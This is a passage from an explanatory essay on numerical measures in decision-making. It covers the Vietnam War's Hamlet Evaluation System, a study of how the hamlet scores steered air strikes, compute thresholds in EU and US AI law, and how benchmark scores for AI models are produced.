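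The interviews were anonymous, but an officer might still hesitate to admit to false reporting. Pool and colleagues' table of monthly rating changes, which covers three of the country's four military regions, has about five increases for every decrease. Conditions may really have improved in 1967, or advisers may have reported good news more readily than bad. The researchers acknowledged that some declines might have gone unreported.

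The best reason to believe the advisers is that little depended on their scores. Most headquarters in the field gave the report to a junior officer and used it mainly for briefings. In 1967 an officer gained almost nothing by reporting a clinic that did not exist, whereas reporting false enemy deaths could advance his career. Pool and colleagues warned that if commanders stressed the report more, advisers might hear "a call to show progress," and they wanted the Army to judge advisers by their candor and accuracy instead.

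Robert Komer, who ran the pacification program in 1967 and 1968, checked the ratings by sending Vietnamese teams to selected hamlets to repeat the evaluation or survey the residents' opinions. Cooper and colleagues regretted that the teams' work became more routine after Komer left in mid-1968, just as the scores were becoming more important.

### The Tet Offensive and the headline figure

According to official figures, about 67 percent of the population lived in relatively secure hamlets before the Tet Offensive. In February 1968 the share fell to about 60 percent. In the northernmost region, where scores were already low, the average security rating fell from 1.54 (a weak D) in January 1967 to 1.29 (an E) in March 1968.

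The drop counts in the system's favor, since it shows that many advisers would report bad news when it was plain enough. By the end of 1968 the national figure was higher than before the offensive. But a reader who had taken 67 percent as a sign that the war was nearly under control now had good reason to distrust the figure. It described hamlets in the previous month and had never been a forecast. Much of the offensive struck cities, which the pacification program had paid little attention to until then, and the units that attacked them had moved in from elsewhere.

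Some of the damage came from how officials had used the total scores. Komer later conceded that the criticism that people had used them simplistically to promote a notion of "progress" had much merit. The problem outlasted the Johnson administration. Hunt writes in *New Directions* that the Nixon White House considered the system's findings vague and ambiguous, and knew that people were skeptical of claims based on its scores.

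### The changes of 1970 and 1971

The command began planning a new version in 1968, ran it beside the old one for six months, and switched over in January 1970. The adviser now answered factual questions instead of assigning grades. Some were monthly and others quarterly, and they included whether the enemy had fired mortars or rockets or made a ground assault, and whether the defenders had repelled it. The questions also covered whole villages, because the first version had left out the thinly populated land between hamlets.

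A computer in Saigon turned the answers into grades. Experts had judged how the answers related to levels of pacification, and the program combined their judgments using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities based on evidence. For example, if experts expected Viet Cong tax collectors to appear in 60 percent of D hamlets in a given month but only 10 percent of B hamlets, a report of tax collection would multiply the odds that a hamlet was a D rather than a B by six.

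This solved the problem of some 250 officers each applying his own standard. It also made the scores harder to manipulate, because the adviser was not supposed to know how his answers affected them. Cooper and colleagues thought this secrecy worked but doubted that it was entirely a good thing. An adviser who saw a low score could not tell which facts had caused it, so he did not know what to fix. The system also stopped using the judgment of experienced advisers, who might notice something that no question covered.

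The new scoring also did not improve the information that went into it. The adviser still had to learn from someone whether the tax collectors had come. If the district chief misled him, the computer would process the false answer by the same rules it used in every province.

In January 1971 the command increased the weight of political factors such as terrorism and the Viet Cong's secret organization in the villages. It also gave advisers a glossary to make their answers more uniform. The glossary defined "sporadically" as one to three times a month and "regularly" as more than half the time.

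The new weights made it harder for schools and roads to compensate for a secret enemy organization that still controlled people through fear. But they also gave more influence to facts that were especially hard to observe. The 1967 interviews had produced no usable ratings of that organization. Choosing the weights also meant judging what pacification was, and data could not show that this judgment was correct.

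Changing a measure can make conditions appear to change. After a modest revision of the first form in May 1967, advisers altered ratings in June in 68 to 91 percent of the sampled districts, depending on the region. In most regions, far fewer did so in the following months. The 1970 version had an advantage because it stored factual answers. Analysts could apply new weights to old answers and compare different years by the same formula. They could not recover what an adviser had seen in 1967 from the letter rating he had chosen.

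A government task force, the Vietnam Special Studies Group, addressed the problem of averages more directly. According to NARA, the group used about ten of the answers to sort hamlets into categories of control. In some of these categories, signs of Viet Cong power ruled out a finding of government control. This rule keeps a good clinic from offsetting an enemy tax collector, but it also lets a single false report override all the other answers.

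The American advisers withdrew in 1972, and South Vietnamese officials did the reporting until the data ended in January 1974. The officials spoke Vietnamese, but they were rating their own government's control of the countryside.

### A useful archive and a poor guide

*Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes the Hamlet Evaluation System as "already highly controversial at the time," and people who have studied it still disagree about its value.

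Political scientists have found the records useful. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) used them to study why armed groups kill civilians, and found that the violence depended on how much control each side had over an area. The insurgents chose individual victims mainly in places they dominated but did not fully control. Few other civil wars have left monthly records of so many small places. Four decades later, some American officers in Afghanistan wanted a similar system.

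Researchers can tolerate some errors that would mislead a general. If every adviser rated his hamlets half a grade too high, comparisons between hamlets would be unaffected, but the national percentage of secure people would be far too high. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of hamlets, but they may be disastrous for a hamlet whose score helps planners choose bombing targets. Errors that differ systematically between hamlets are a problem for researchers too. Advisers visited dangerous hamlets less often, for instance. The grades also partly reflected violence, so anyone who uses them to explain violence has to avoid counting the same events twice.

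In the RAND study *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), Ben Connable argues against using such a system to run a war because centralized reporting removes the local context that gives a number its meaning. A month without attacks may mean that the government has driven the insurgents out of a hamlet, or that the insurgents control it so firmly that they have no need to attack. Someone who knows the hamlet can usually tell which is true, but nobody can tell from a national average that combines its count with thousands of others.

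Kalyvas and Kocher's research strengthens this argument, even though it relies on the hamlet data. If violence depends on control in the way they found, a low level of violence cannot by itself show which side is in charge.

Connable proposes "contextual assessment" instead. Units would write accounts of their own areas, using numbers where these helped, and each higher headquarters would add its analysis while keeping the local reports available. This would preserve the explanation for a quiet month, but it would also leave more room for wishful reporting and make districts hard to compare. It would also give a president no simple measure of whether the war was going better than last year.

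Cooper and colleagues had recommended a compromise in 1972 that kept a standardized system like the hamlet scores but added assessments by well-qualified observers, separate intelligence on the enemy's plans, and a small group outside the normal chain of command to check the reports. They also urged senior officials to be very cautious with totals from which "vital qualifications" had been "summarized out." Their proposal would have cost more than either system alone, and it required leaders to read more than the summary. Its great advantage was that disagreements between the scores and the observers would have given someone a reason to go and look at the hamlet.

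## Air strikes guided by hamlet scores

From 1970, American planners also used the hamlet scores to help decide where to bomb. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, by the economists Dell and Querubin (2017), estimates the effects. The way the scores were rounded happened to create something close to an experiment, whereas most other evidence about the use of numbers in the war consists of recollections and correlations.

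The Air Force had recently made it easier to plan strikes without knowing much about each target. *Seventh Air Force Tactical Air Control Center Operations* (Wade, 1968), an official history that was secret at the time, describes the change. Until May 30, 1968, a ground commander who wanted a planned strike had to send the target's coordinates, a description and the result he hoped for. After that date, commanders received 70 percent of their planned flights as a weekly allotment and did not have to justify each target in advance. The allotment was based partly on the "security of population centers."

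Wade wrote before the new hamlet rating existed. Dell and Querubin cite an Air Force history from the following year that lists hamlet security among the factors in planning each week's missions, along with enemy movements, the positions of friendly troops and the goals for the region. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not made in response to fresh intelligence. A planner with many flights to assign and little current information had good reason to look at a hamlet's rating.

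### From 169 answers to one grade

The revised form had 169 questions about security, politics and the economy. The computer sorted most of them into 19 groups and gave each hamlet a score for each group. It first treated the five grades as equally likely, then revised their probabilities after each answer.

Here is an invented group with two questions. The adviser reports that the enemy did not attack this month and that the hamlet chief sleeps at home instead of in a guarded town. The "chance" columns give the probability of each answer in a hamlet of a given grade.

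| Grade | Points | Starting probability | Chance of "no attack" | Probability after first answer | Chance of "sleeps at home" | Probability after second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20% | 90% | 45% | 80% | 62.1% |
| B | 4 | 20% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 31.0% |
| C | 3 | 20% | 30% | 15% | 20% | 5.2% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.9% |
| E | 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.9% |

To get each new column of probabilities, the computer multiplies a grade's current probability by the chance of the answer, then rescales the five results so that they add up to 100 percent. The score is the average number of points, weighted by these probabilities:

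score = 5*p*(A) + 4*p*(B) + 3*p*(C) + 2*p*(D) + *p*(E).

This comes to 4.05 after the first answer and 4.53 after the second. The computer rounded to the nearest whole number, so the hamlet gets a 5, or an A, for this group.

The "chance" columns came from a survey of officers in the field, each of whom was told that "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor." Their estimates differed widely. The designers discarded the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. In the example, if the officers had estimated a 30 percent chance, instead of 20, that the chief of a C hamlet sleeps at home, the score would have been 4.49 and the hamlet would have been rated B.

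The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. A hamlet with 4.51 in both groups therefore became an A, while one with 5.0 and 4.49 became a B despite its higher average. Planners saw only the overall grade, and the unrounded scores never left the computer's memory, so nobody could tell which B hamlets had nearly been A's.

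### Comparing hamlets on either side of a cutoff

Simply comparing bombed hamlets with the rest would be misleading, because planners tended to bomb places where the insurgents were already strong. Those places might have done worse even without the bombing.

A hamlet that scores 4.49 is hardly different from one that scores 4.51, but the first is graded B and the second A. If planners bomb B hamlets more often, the cutoff assigns the extra bombing almost at random. Later differences between large groups of hamlets just below and just above the cutoff should then be due to the extra bombing, as long as the grade affected nothing else.

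Dell and Querubin had to reconstruct the unrounded scores to make this comparison. They found the probability tables in uncataloged papers at Fort McNair in Washington and the advisers' answers on old computer tapes, which had survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. Their calculations reproduced all the rounded scores on the tapes. They counted a month as "bombed" if aircraft or artillery struck in or near a populated part of the village. They believe aircraft explain most of the differences at the cutoffs.

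The approximate monthly chance of being hit changed like this:

| Cutoff | Share of observations | Chance just above | Chance just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 35% | 5% | 10% |
| B to C | 46% | 25% | 30% |
| C to D | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| D to E | 3% | 55% | nearly 75% |

Unlike the trigger in the ambulance example, a grade of B did not automatically bring an air strike. Planners also had other information, and they hit the weakest B hamlets more than twice as often as the strongest. But the grade still affected targeting. Across all four cutoffs, falling just below one raised the share of months with strikes in the next quarter by 5.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 28 percent.

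The table also shows that four-fifths of the evidence comes from the upper two cutoffs. The study therefore mainly concerns hamlets that the government considered fairly secure, not Viet Cong strongholds.

### Was it really the bombing?

Dell and Querubin first checked whether hamlets on either side of the cutoffs were alike before they received their scores. They compared 43 characteristics from the preceding quarter, including past bombing, guerrilla activity and school access. Only two differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce in 43 comparisons, and both concerned the goods available in the hamlet. Enemy attacks had been similar on both sides since 1964.

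The 1969 pilot provides a better test because the computer calculated the scores that year, but the command did not send them out. If hamlets just below a cutoff differed in some hidden way that attracted bombs, planners should have hit them more often in 1969 too. They did not bomb those hamlets more often in the next quarter or in later years, and the extra bombing appeared only once planners could see the grades.

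Dell and Querubin also tested whether the grade affected where the command sent soldiers or aid. They found no jump at the cutoffs in ground operations, naval attacks, local defense forces or development teams in the quarter after scoring.

The researchers also tested whether the bombing had merely moved insurgents around. If fighters left nearby villages to recruit among angry survivors, a bombed village could get worse while the district as a whole stayed the same. The researchers found little sign of effects within ten kilometers or in the same Viet Cong administrative district, and the effects they did find there were mostly in the same direction as those in the bombed villages. The bombed villages also had more village guerrilla squads, whose members were local people.

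The most serious worry is that many of the results come from the same advisers' reports that produced the scores, and an adviser might have reported more enemy activity after a strike to justify it. But the estimated effect on security was similar in the year after the Americans left, when South Vietnamese officials did the reporting. In a smaller set of opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, residents of hamlets just below the cutoffs also reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police as less effective. Both sources had faults, but neither relied on American advisers' reports.

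### More guerrillas and less government

Hamlets just below a cutoff had strikes in 4.4 percentage points more months over the rest of the American war. They were also about 4.5 points more likely to have an active guerrilla squad in their village in a given quarter. Dividing the second difference by the first gives the effect of bombing:

4.5 / 4.4 ≈ 1.03 points of guerrilla activity per point of bombing.

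The average hamlet had strikes in 26 percent of months. The study estimates that this average level of bombing, compared with none, raised the chance of a guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points (1.03 × 26). The table gives the main results in this form, and its last column shows 95 percent ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points | Range |
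|---|---|---|---|
| Active village guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Active Viet Cong political organization | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a month | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| Participation in noncommunist civic groups | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

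Every result suggests that the bombing worked against both its military purpose and the larger American aim of building a government that people would support. The size of the harm is much less certain. The cutoffs changed bombing by only a few points, and the estimates are scaled up about sixfold on the assumption that each additional month of strikes does about as much harm as the last. The ranges may also be too narrow, because the usual formulas can understate uncertainty when a cutoff has only a modest effect on the treatment, in this case bombing.

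Several other outcomes showed no clear change, including health care, youth groups and hamlet population. Dell and Querubin found no sign that bombing drove villagers into the cities on the scale some American strategists had hoped for. Those strategists wanted villagers in the cities because the government could control them more easily there.

They cannot be certain why bombing had these effects, but there are plausible reasons. Half of the bombs from an F-105, a common bomber, fell more than 447 feet from the target, so pilots could hit a village but not single out a guerrilla who lived there. In a summary of the research for VoxEU, they point to interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, which showed that grievances against the government were a strong motive for joining the Viet Cong, particularly when American or South Vietnamese attacks had killed a civilian relative.

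### How the score fed on itself

Bombing changed the conditions that the next score measured. A hamlet at 4.49 became a B, so planners were more likely to bomb it than a nearly identical hamlet at 4.51. Average bombing lowered a hamlet's chance of being in the more secure of two groups that quarter by 19 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 65 percent. The advisers recorded the deterioration, the next score fell, and planners had more reason to bomb the hamlet again.

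The bombing figures suggest that the effect lasted well beyond the first quarter. Suppose a hamlet had eight quarters left before the Americans withdrew. If rounding down had added 5.4 points of bombing in the first quarter and nothing afterward, the average increase over the eight quarters would have been about 0.7 points. The actual average increase was 4.4. To produce that average, about 94 percent of the extra bombing in each quarter would have to carry over into the next. Some of this may have been habit, if planners kept returning to places they had already hit, but the measured fall in security is direct evidence for the loop.

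The loop could also make a meaningless distinction look like a good prediction. Someone who checked a year later would have found that hamlets just below the cutoff had become more dangerous than those just above it, and might have concluded that the grades were accurate predictions, when the response to the grades had caused the difference.

This problem differs from the one Goodhart and Campbell described because nobody had to falsify an answer. Dell and Querubin found no suspicious bunching of hamlets on either side of the cutoffs. The next score could accurately describe the hamlet's new condition and still lead planners to repeat the mistake.

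### Would better scores or no scores have helped?

Dell and Querubin report that large changes in a score corresponded closely to changes in security. The difference between 4.49 and 4.51 was meaningless, but the results do not show that the scores were inaccurate.

Printing the scores to two decimal places would have shown planners how little separated the two hamlets, but bombing either one would have been no wiser. If planners had bombed more as the unrounded score fell, the sudden jumps in bombing would have disappeared, but the strikes might have done as much harm. Because rounding made the choice between the two hamlets arbitrary, researchers can now measure the damage. The damage came from the belief that bombing near an insecure hamlet would make it more secure.

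The study also cannot show whether officers without scores would have chosen better, because it compares hamlets under the same system rather than planners with and without scores. Those officers would still have had their weekly allotments of flights, and might have sent them to other villages based on a rumor or an old report. The study provides little evidence about strikes on known, valuable targets, which planners would have ordered whatever the grade.

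The study also compared hamlets on either side of a military boundary, which gives some idea of the alternatives to heavy firepower. The Marines, who commanded the northernmost region, put more effort into local security and development than the Army did in the region to the south. Hamlets just on the Marine side had fewer Viet Cong attacks and better access to schools and health care. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the cutoffs, because it covers only 302 hamlets and the two services may have differed in other ways. It also compares strategies for the war rather than ways of choosing targets.

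Other research on bombardment is mixed. An earlier study by Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas also found that bombing in Vietnam increased insurgent activity. Dell and Querubin consider its method less reliable because it used earlier insurgent activity to predict the bombing, and that activity could have affected later activity directly. Lyall, by contrast, found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in Chechen villages that Russian forces had shelled. Bombardment may therefore not backfire everywhere, and the Vietnamese estimates are a poor basis for a general rule.

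American commanders could have learned much of this during the war by saving the unrounded scores and following the hamlets on each side of a cutoff. They already collected security reports every month, but those reports went into the next score. Planners used that score to help decide where to bomb, and they could not tell from it alone whether the last strikes had worked.

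## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Unlike the hamlet grades, the compute thresholds in AI law trigger new legal duties for developers that cross them, even if nobody has shown that their models are dangerous.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and the American threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

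Lawmakers chose to measure training compute because research on scaling laws showed that language models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computation. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities," and the drafters expected to adjust the measure.

### Four rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

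The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, if the models pose "systemic risk" because their capabilities match those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to test the model, partly by attacking it to find its weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

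A presumption can be wrong, so the Act allows exceptions in both directions. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

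The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make the first kind of exception hard to get. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a capable model harmless, and its duties continue while the Commission considers its request.

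The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. EU legislators had amended the Act a few months earlier. One amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026, still has the 10²⁵ threshold.

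California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes. Developers of covered models must publish reports on them and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The compute threshold is part of the law's definition of a frontier model, so a developer cannot avoid these requirements by showing that its model is weak.

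New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a heavily revised one in March 2026, which closely follows California's law and uses the same 10²⁶ training-compute threshold. The first version identified large developers by their spending on computation (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The revised version instead uses a revenue test identical to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The two laws still have different deadlines for reporting a safety incident, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

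| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Can a developer rebut it? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ | Revoked | No | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force, with fines since August | Yes, exceptionally | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | No | Legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Begins January 1, 2027 | No | Legislature |

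New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives the total:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the training compute, *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. About two of them go into the model's prediction and about four into working out how to adjust the parameter afterward.

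Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1, whose largest version came out in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

*C* ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

This amount of training compute is almost four times the European threshold and less than two-fifths of the American one. The model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but falls outside the frontier AI laws of California and New York.

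The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on chips that can do 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent of top speed, which is close to what Meta reported, the estimate is 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The two estimates differ by 16 percent, and Llama falls on the same side of every threshold under both.

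Providers may use any method whose result they believe to be accurate within 30 percent. A reported figure from about 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ could therefore be on either side of the European threshold. The margin makes no difference for models farther from the threshold. The crossover point in Vietnam required a more accurate count, but training runs vary in compute by factors of ten or a hundred, so a rough count is usually enough.

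Deciding which computation to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. The Commission counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the developer discards. It does not count safety tests, or failed experiments that contributed nothing beyond what the researchers learned from them.

The guidelines also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission supports this with eight unnamed models. One has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ operations and puts it above the threshold. Another has more than six times as many parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, so it falls below, at 7.5 × 10²². The Commission treats the threshold only as a guide. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even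 if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

### What the measure does well

A regulator can learn roughly how much computation a large training run will use before it begins. Developers have to reserve thousands of chips in advance, so they can estimate the amount, and the Commission expects them to do so beforehand. Nobody can test the model's dangerous abilities at that point, because the model does not exist yet.

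Training compute is also simple to calculate and fairly easy to check. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, suggests requiring providers to report two compute estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's size, so that officials can look for inconsistencies. Cloud companies could confirm how many chips a customer used without seeing the model. A model that performs unusually well for its reported compute would also warrant closer examination.

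These checks have gaps. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives officials access to cloud companies' data, and they doubted that anyone could reliably find every unreported training run without new laws or international agreements. In *Import AI 446*, Clark reports that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt thinks direct regulation will need better ways to measure and account for compute. Even so, an auditor can check a reported compute count against electricity bills and chip purchases, while auditors of body counts usually had no comparable records.

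Small developers also fall below the thresholds, because that much computation is expensive. If a chip like Meta's rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its top speed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. The second figure is consistent with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the training also cost more than $100 million.

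But the protection weakens as chips improve. If the price of an operation halves every two years, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs $3.5 million after four years. A revenue test like California's protects small companies more directly, but a well-funded start-up with little revenue can train an enormous model and still avoid the heaviest duties.

### More ability from less counted compute

In December 2024, five months after the release of the largest Llama 3.1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and only those count in the formula. Its main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the largest Llama on most of the tests it ran. V3 used less than a tenth of that model's training compute and a third of the amount that triggers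 the European presumption.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. R1 scored about 80 percent on a hard mathematics competition for American high school students, compared with 39 percent for V3. The extra training took about 5 percent as many chip-hours as training V3, so R1 also stayed far below the 10²⁵ threshold.

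Much of R1's advantage comes from computation during use. Writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning before answering takes about a hundred times as much computation as writing 200, but it does not change a model's training compute. The shift toward computation during use began with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, and Erben and colleagues list it as one reason why the link between compute in the main training run and capability has weakened.

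Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, loosens the link in another way. Suppose that a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which a model as large as Llama 3.1 wrote for the purpose. The calculation under the Commission's guidelines looks like this:

| Computation | Operations | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the smaller model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
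| Generating the trillion tokens | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes, if they stay private |
| Training the larger model | 38 × 10²⁴ | No |

The counted total is 7.1 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Including the larger model's training would raise it to 4.5 × 10²⁵. The Commission's choice to exclude that training is understandable, because otherwise a tiny model for a phone could be presumed to pose systemic risk merely because a large model was used to train it. But the count therefore omits much of the computation that the smaller model benefits from.

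Similar gaps appear when one company modifies another's model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the second company normally takes on a provider's duties only if it adds more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could therefore add more training compute than the threshold for a new model without taking on those duties.

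Erben and colleagues warn that each definition of what counts toward a compute threshold gives developers an incentive to design around it. This incentive is probably weak for the largest companies, which gain far more from a better model than from avoiding paperwork by training a smaller one. It is stronger for a company whose next model would slightly exceed the threshold.

### Which way to move the line

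Everyone involved seems to agree that the 10²⁵ threshold is out of date, but there are reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The largest training runs also keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024.

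A simple projection shows how quickly these two reasons diverge. Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁶ operations in the first year and grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, while better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third of the previous year's level.

| Years later | Largest run | Line that catches runs at least a tenth as large | Line that catches the ability 10²⁵ bought at the start |
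|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

After three years the two lines differ by a factor of almost 2,500. The choice between them depends on the law's purpose, so measurement cannot settle it. A regulator who wants early warning of new abilities should watch the largest training runs and raise the line. One who worries that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon should lower it, because that help remains just as dangerous when newer models can do more. Society may learn to defend itself against an old ability, as Erben and colleagues point out, but the danger remains until it does.

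The AI Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that the required level will rise over time. This favors raising the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶, because the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the Commission to review the threshold twice a year and to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since it has limited staff to examine them. They also describe tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its compute, as in the table's third column.

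Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The two governments had little to gain by disputing how many operations a model had used, so they argued about where to set the threshold. McNamara's threshold for assured destruction had moved in much the same way.

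The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it has been slow to act. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. One advantage of waiting is that it keeps the rules stable for companies planning long training runs, which need to know which rules will apply when the runs finish.

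The Commission may also add other measures. Its AI Office has mentioned further thresholds, and the guidelines leave open the use of benchmarks, although benchmarks have their own validity problems. California's process is slower because the legislature has to enact any change, though a state department will advise every year on whether the definitions still fit the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested before SB 53 passed, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to prepare to replace the metric itself as well as to adjust the threshold.

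### An input that decides where to look

Like the old defense budget headings that McKean criticized, training compute measures an input. A developer could use 10²⁶ operations to train either a badly designed model or an excellent one.

This would be a serious flaw if the compute count determined whether a model was safe enough to sell. In California it mainly determines who must disclose information, and in the EU it determines who must test. How much an EU provider must do to reduce risks depends largely on the test results. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, since the provider must protect the model even if the results are not alarming. The provider of a weak model above the threshold pays for tests it may not have needed, but it can ask the Commission for an exemption.

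As an input measure, training compute has an advantage over a test score. A developer can lower a test score by training a model to do badly on the test, but to lower the compute count without misreporting it, the developer must train less, use a method that needs less compute, or move work into a category that the rules exclude.

Mistakes below the threshold are more worrying because no one has to look for them. If a capable model is trained with less compute than the threshold, its developer doesn't have to notify regulators or test it for systemic risk. In the EU, the Commission can still designate such a model using other evidence, such as its number of users, its degree of autonomy and the tools it can operate, but someone first has to notice the model and gather that evidence. The Commission's February list gave priority to reviewing the threshold but put further work on the systemic-risk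 criteria among the items it could postpone.

California has no comparable power. The legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this might require another law (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). If a model like DeepSeek's R1 proved dangerous, the Commission could designate it and demand tests, but California could not treat it as a frontier model under SB 53 until its developer had used almost thirty times as much compute.

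## Benchmark scores as evidence about AI models

Benchmarks test what a model can do, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know than the amount of compute used to train it. A benchmark result is usually a single percentage, but it depends on many choices by the people who wrote the test and the people who ran it.

### From a task to a headline number

From August 2024 until early 2026, developers widely used the SWE-bench Verified benchmark to show how well their models could repair software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. The tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. Engineers screened 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500. For each task, the model receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes its own repair. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and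 that nothing else has broken. The score is the share of tasks for which the model's repair passes every test.

Whoever runs a benchmark also has to decide how to word the instructions. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organization Epoch AI, compares four software packages that test models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Each package uses different instructions. When Epoch AI varied the wording and the randomness of the answers, one model's scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, though chance alone could explain that range with only 198 questions.

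A model that repairs software needs a program, called a scaffold, that carries out its commands and returns the results. Epoch AI found that the choice of scaffold affected scores on software repair tasks more than any other part of the test setup.

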